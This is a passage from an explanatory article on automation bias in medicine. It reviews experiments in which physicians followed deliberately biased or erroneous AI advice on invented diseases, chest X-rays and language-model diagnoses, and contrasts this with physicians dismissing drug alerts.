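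Part of the physicians' mistake in the first experiment is understandable, because their own decisions made the AI's labels look right. They treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones, so about 19 patients recovered in the "high" group and 14 in the "low" group. Counting recoveries in each group would have seemed to confirm the labels. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

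That excuse does not apply to the second experiment. Treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, however many patients the physician treated. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which was plain evidence that the drug did nothing. Yet its ratings were almost the same as those of the drug that worked.

The rating of 51 for the "low" group in the first experiment was probably accurate only by luck, because physicians gave nearly the same rating when the drug was useless. In both experiments, the ratings for the "high" group were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That would explain why they overrated the useless drug, but not why they rated it 20 points lower for the "low" group.

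After the last patient, the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The second experiment did not repeat the question. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who found the AI more reliable, or who liked AI in general, to follow the labels more closely, but neither opinion significantly affected whom they treated.

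These experiments don't show that physicians trust an AI more than another source, because neither included a group that received the same labels from a human expert or a group that received no labels. The team had run the same task in 2025 with anonymous internet users, without attributing the labels to an AI, and found the same pattern.

### Biased readings of chest X-rays

In a larger study with realistic cases, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. The clinicians read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease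 were present.

The clinicians worked through two cases without AI to establish a baseline and six with an AI model's predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the team had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also received explanations showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that used low bone density in patients over 80, although bone density has no bearing on the diagnosis.

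Baseline accuracy was 73 percent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Since the clinicians made three judgments per patient, a drop of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake for every three patients. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

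The tool helps on average only if the gains from its sound advice outweigh the losses from its biased advice. By these figures, the model would have to give sound advice for about 80 percent of patients (11.3 ÷ 14.2) for clinicians without explanations to break even. With explanations, the share is about 67 percent, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the small gain from explaining biased advice was not statistically significant.

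The failure of the explanations surprised the researchers. Jabbour told MDedge that the team had made the explanations obvious, showing the model focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the image, and had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the prediction. The clinicians may not have looked closely, or may not have known how to interpret such an image. The researchers suggest that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better.

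*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a recent experiment with primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

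### Wrong answers from a language model

Errors in a language model's advice may be harder to spot than a heatmap over the wrong part of an X-ray, because the model writes fluently and gives reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of such errors with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

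The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The control group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the registration copied by MedPath, the errors were subtle but recognizable to a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

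Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with unchanged advice and 73.3 percent with advice that contained errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the averages cover all six cases, and the errors did not lower scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

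In the trial, wrong AI advice could still mislead physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

Doctors do not always adopt what a language model proposes, though. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with access would have gained most of those points by copying its answers. Because physicians in the other trial accepted bad advice, the two results together suggest that difficulty telling good advice from bad is as much a problem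 as excessive trust.

Automation bias is easier to reduce if physicians know which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI, who received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The researchers derived the rating from the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

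The traffic light is itself a kind of alert, and the experiment tested it under unusually favorable conditions because half of the advice was wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 90 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 450 of the 475 red lights are correct, a positive predictive value of 95 percent. If only 20 are wrong, 18 of the 67 red lights are correct, or 27 percent. In a clinic with a good model, most red lights would therefore be false warnings, and physicians could learn to disregard them as they do drug alerts.

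### Why doctors dismiss warnings but follow advice

A drug alert opens after the doctor has chosen a drug and entered the order, so accepting it means undoing a decision. In these experiments, physicians had the label or recommendation before they had settled on an answer, so it could shape that answer. Dismissing an alert and following early advice may both come from a tendency to stay with the first plausible answer. In the San Francisco case, the resident and the pharmacist both had 160 in mind before the software warned them.

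| | Drug alert | AI advice in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| When it reaches the doctor | After the order | Before the decision |
| Easiest response | Dismiss it | Follow it |
| What the doctor knows of its record | Thousands of past alerts, mostly unhelpful | Nothing, or a run of correct answers |
| What it takes to disagree | A click, perhaps with a reason from a list | An independent judgment of the case |

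Timing cannot be the whole explanation. Penda's red alerts also appeared after the clinician had entered a diagnosis or treatment, and clinicians still followed most of them at least in part. Nearly all of those alerts were sound, unlike the drug alerts in the Seoul emergency department, so doctors may be following sources that are usually right.

Physicians can quickly come to trust AI advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists had a smaller drop,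 from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

Deferring to a source that is usually right can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question, the doctor is right with probability d and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

a(1 − d) ÷ [a(1 − d) + d(1 − a)]

If a doctor is right 73 percent of the time, as at baseline in the Michigan study, and believes the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in about 68 percent of their disagreements. The doctor should then switch to the AI's answer unless the case offers a particular reason not to. If the AI is right only half of the time, the chance falls to 27 percent and the doctor should keep the original answer. These figures assume that the doctor and the AI make errors independently. Real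 errors are seldom independent, since a confusing X-ray can mislead both, but the better choice still depends on the AI's record.

So a doctor can sensibly dismiss sepsis alerts that are right 5 percent of the time and follow a tool believed to be right 85 percent of the time. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues misjudged the tool's accuracy. They started with no information about it, probably assumed that somebody had validated the tool, and did not revise that assumption after 60 outcomes. They had not had time to grow tired of the labels, so alert fatigue cannot explain why they missed the fault. If a hospital's classifier failed in this way and doctors kept following it, overrides would not rise, and the hospital would miss a possible sign of drift.

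Rejecting a suggested diagnosis also takes more work than closing a drug alert, which takes seconds, because the physician has to read the X-ray and the notes as if the suggestion weren't there. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. Because the disease was invented, the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the label against and could learn that it was wrong only from the recoveries.

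Nobody has separated these explanations, because none of the experiments varied the timing, the record and the effort one at a time. An easy first step would be to randomly assign half of the physicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice. If early advice sways physicians, those who answered first should follow the wrong advice less often.

### From the vignette to the ward

The experiments probably exaggerate how often doctors would follow wrong advice at work. No patient could come to harm, so participants had less reason to check the advice. People in studies also tend to assume that their instructions are true, so a physician told that an AI has sorted the patients may take the labels as given. Vinas and colleagues concede that their physicians may have been sensible to defer to the system, because they knew nothing about the disease. They think a warning that the classifier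 was experimental might have made participants give more weight to the recoveries.

The physicians also had not used the tool before. A doctor who has used one for a year may have seen it make mistakes and learned when to ignore it. In a real consultation, the doctor can also ask another question, order a test or wait a day, any of which could reveal an error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of an unfolding conversation.

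Other features of these experiments make errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. The 223 physicians saw 60 patients with the same disease in a row and learned each outcome immediately. A hospital doctor might see such patients months apart and never learn many of their outcomes. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and time pressure at work is likely to make such errors worse, according to the editorial that accompanied the Michigan study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope. Wrong advice was also frequent. A doctor using a tool that is rarely wrong would have little reason to stay on guard, although patients would also be exposed to fewer errors.

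Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the usual measures, such as clinicians' trust in an AI, their reliance on it and their performance on the AI's own task, often fail to show when it is useful to them. A doctor on a ward rarely has to assign a patient to one of two categories. The doctor would consider the AI's label alongside many other pieces of information, and a wrong label might not change the treatment.

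Researchers cannot ethically feed wrong advice into real care, so evidence from practice has to come from errors that a system makes on its own. With the 42 bad red alerts from Penda, an estimate of how often clinicians follow such advice would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 100 bad alerts. At Penda's rate of 42 in 1,000, physicians would have to review about 2,300 red alerts to find that many.
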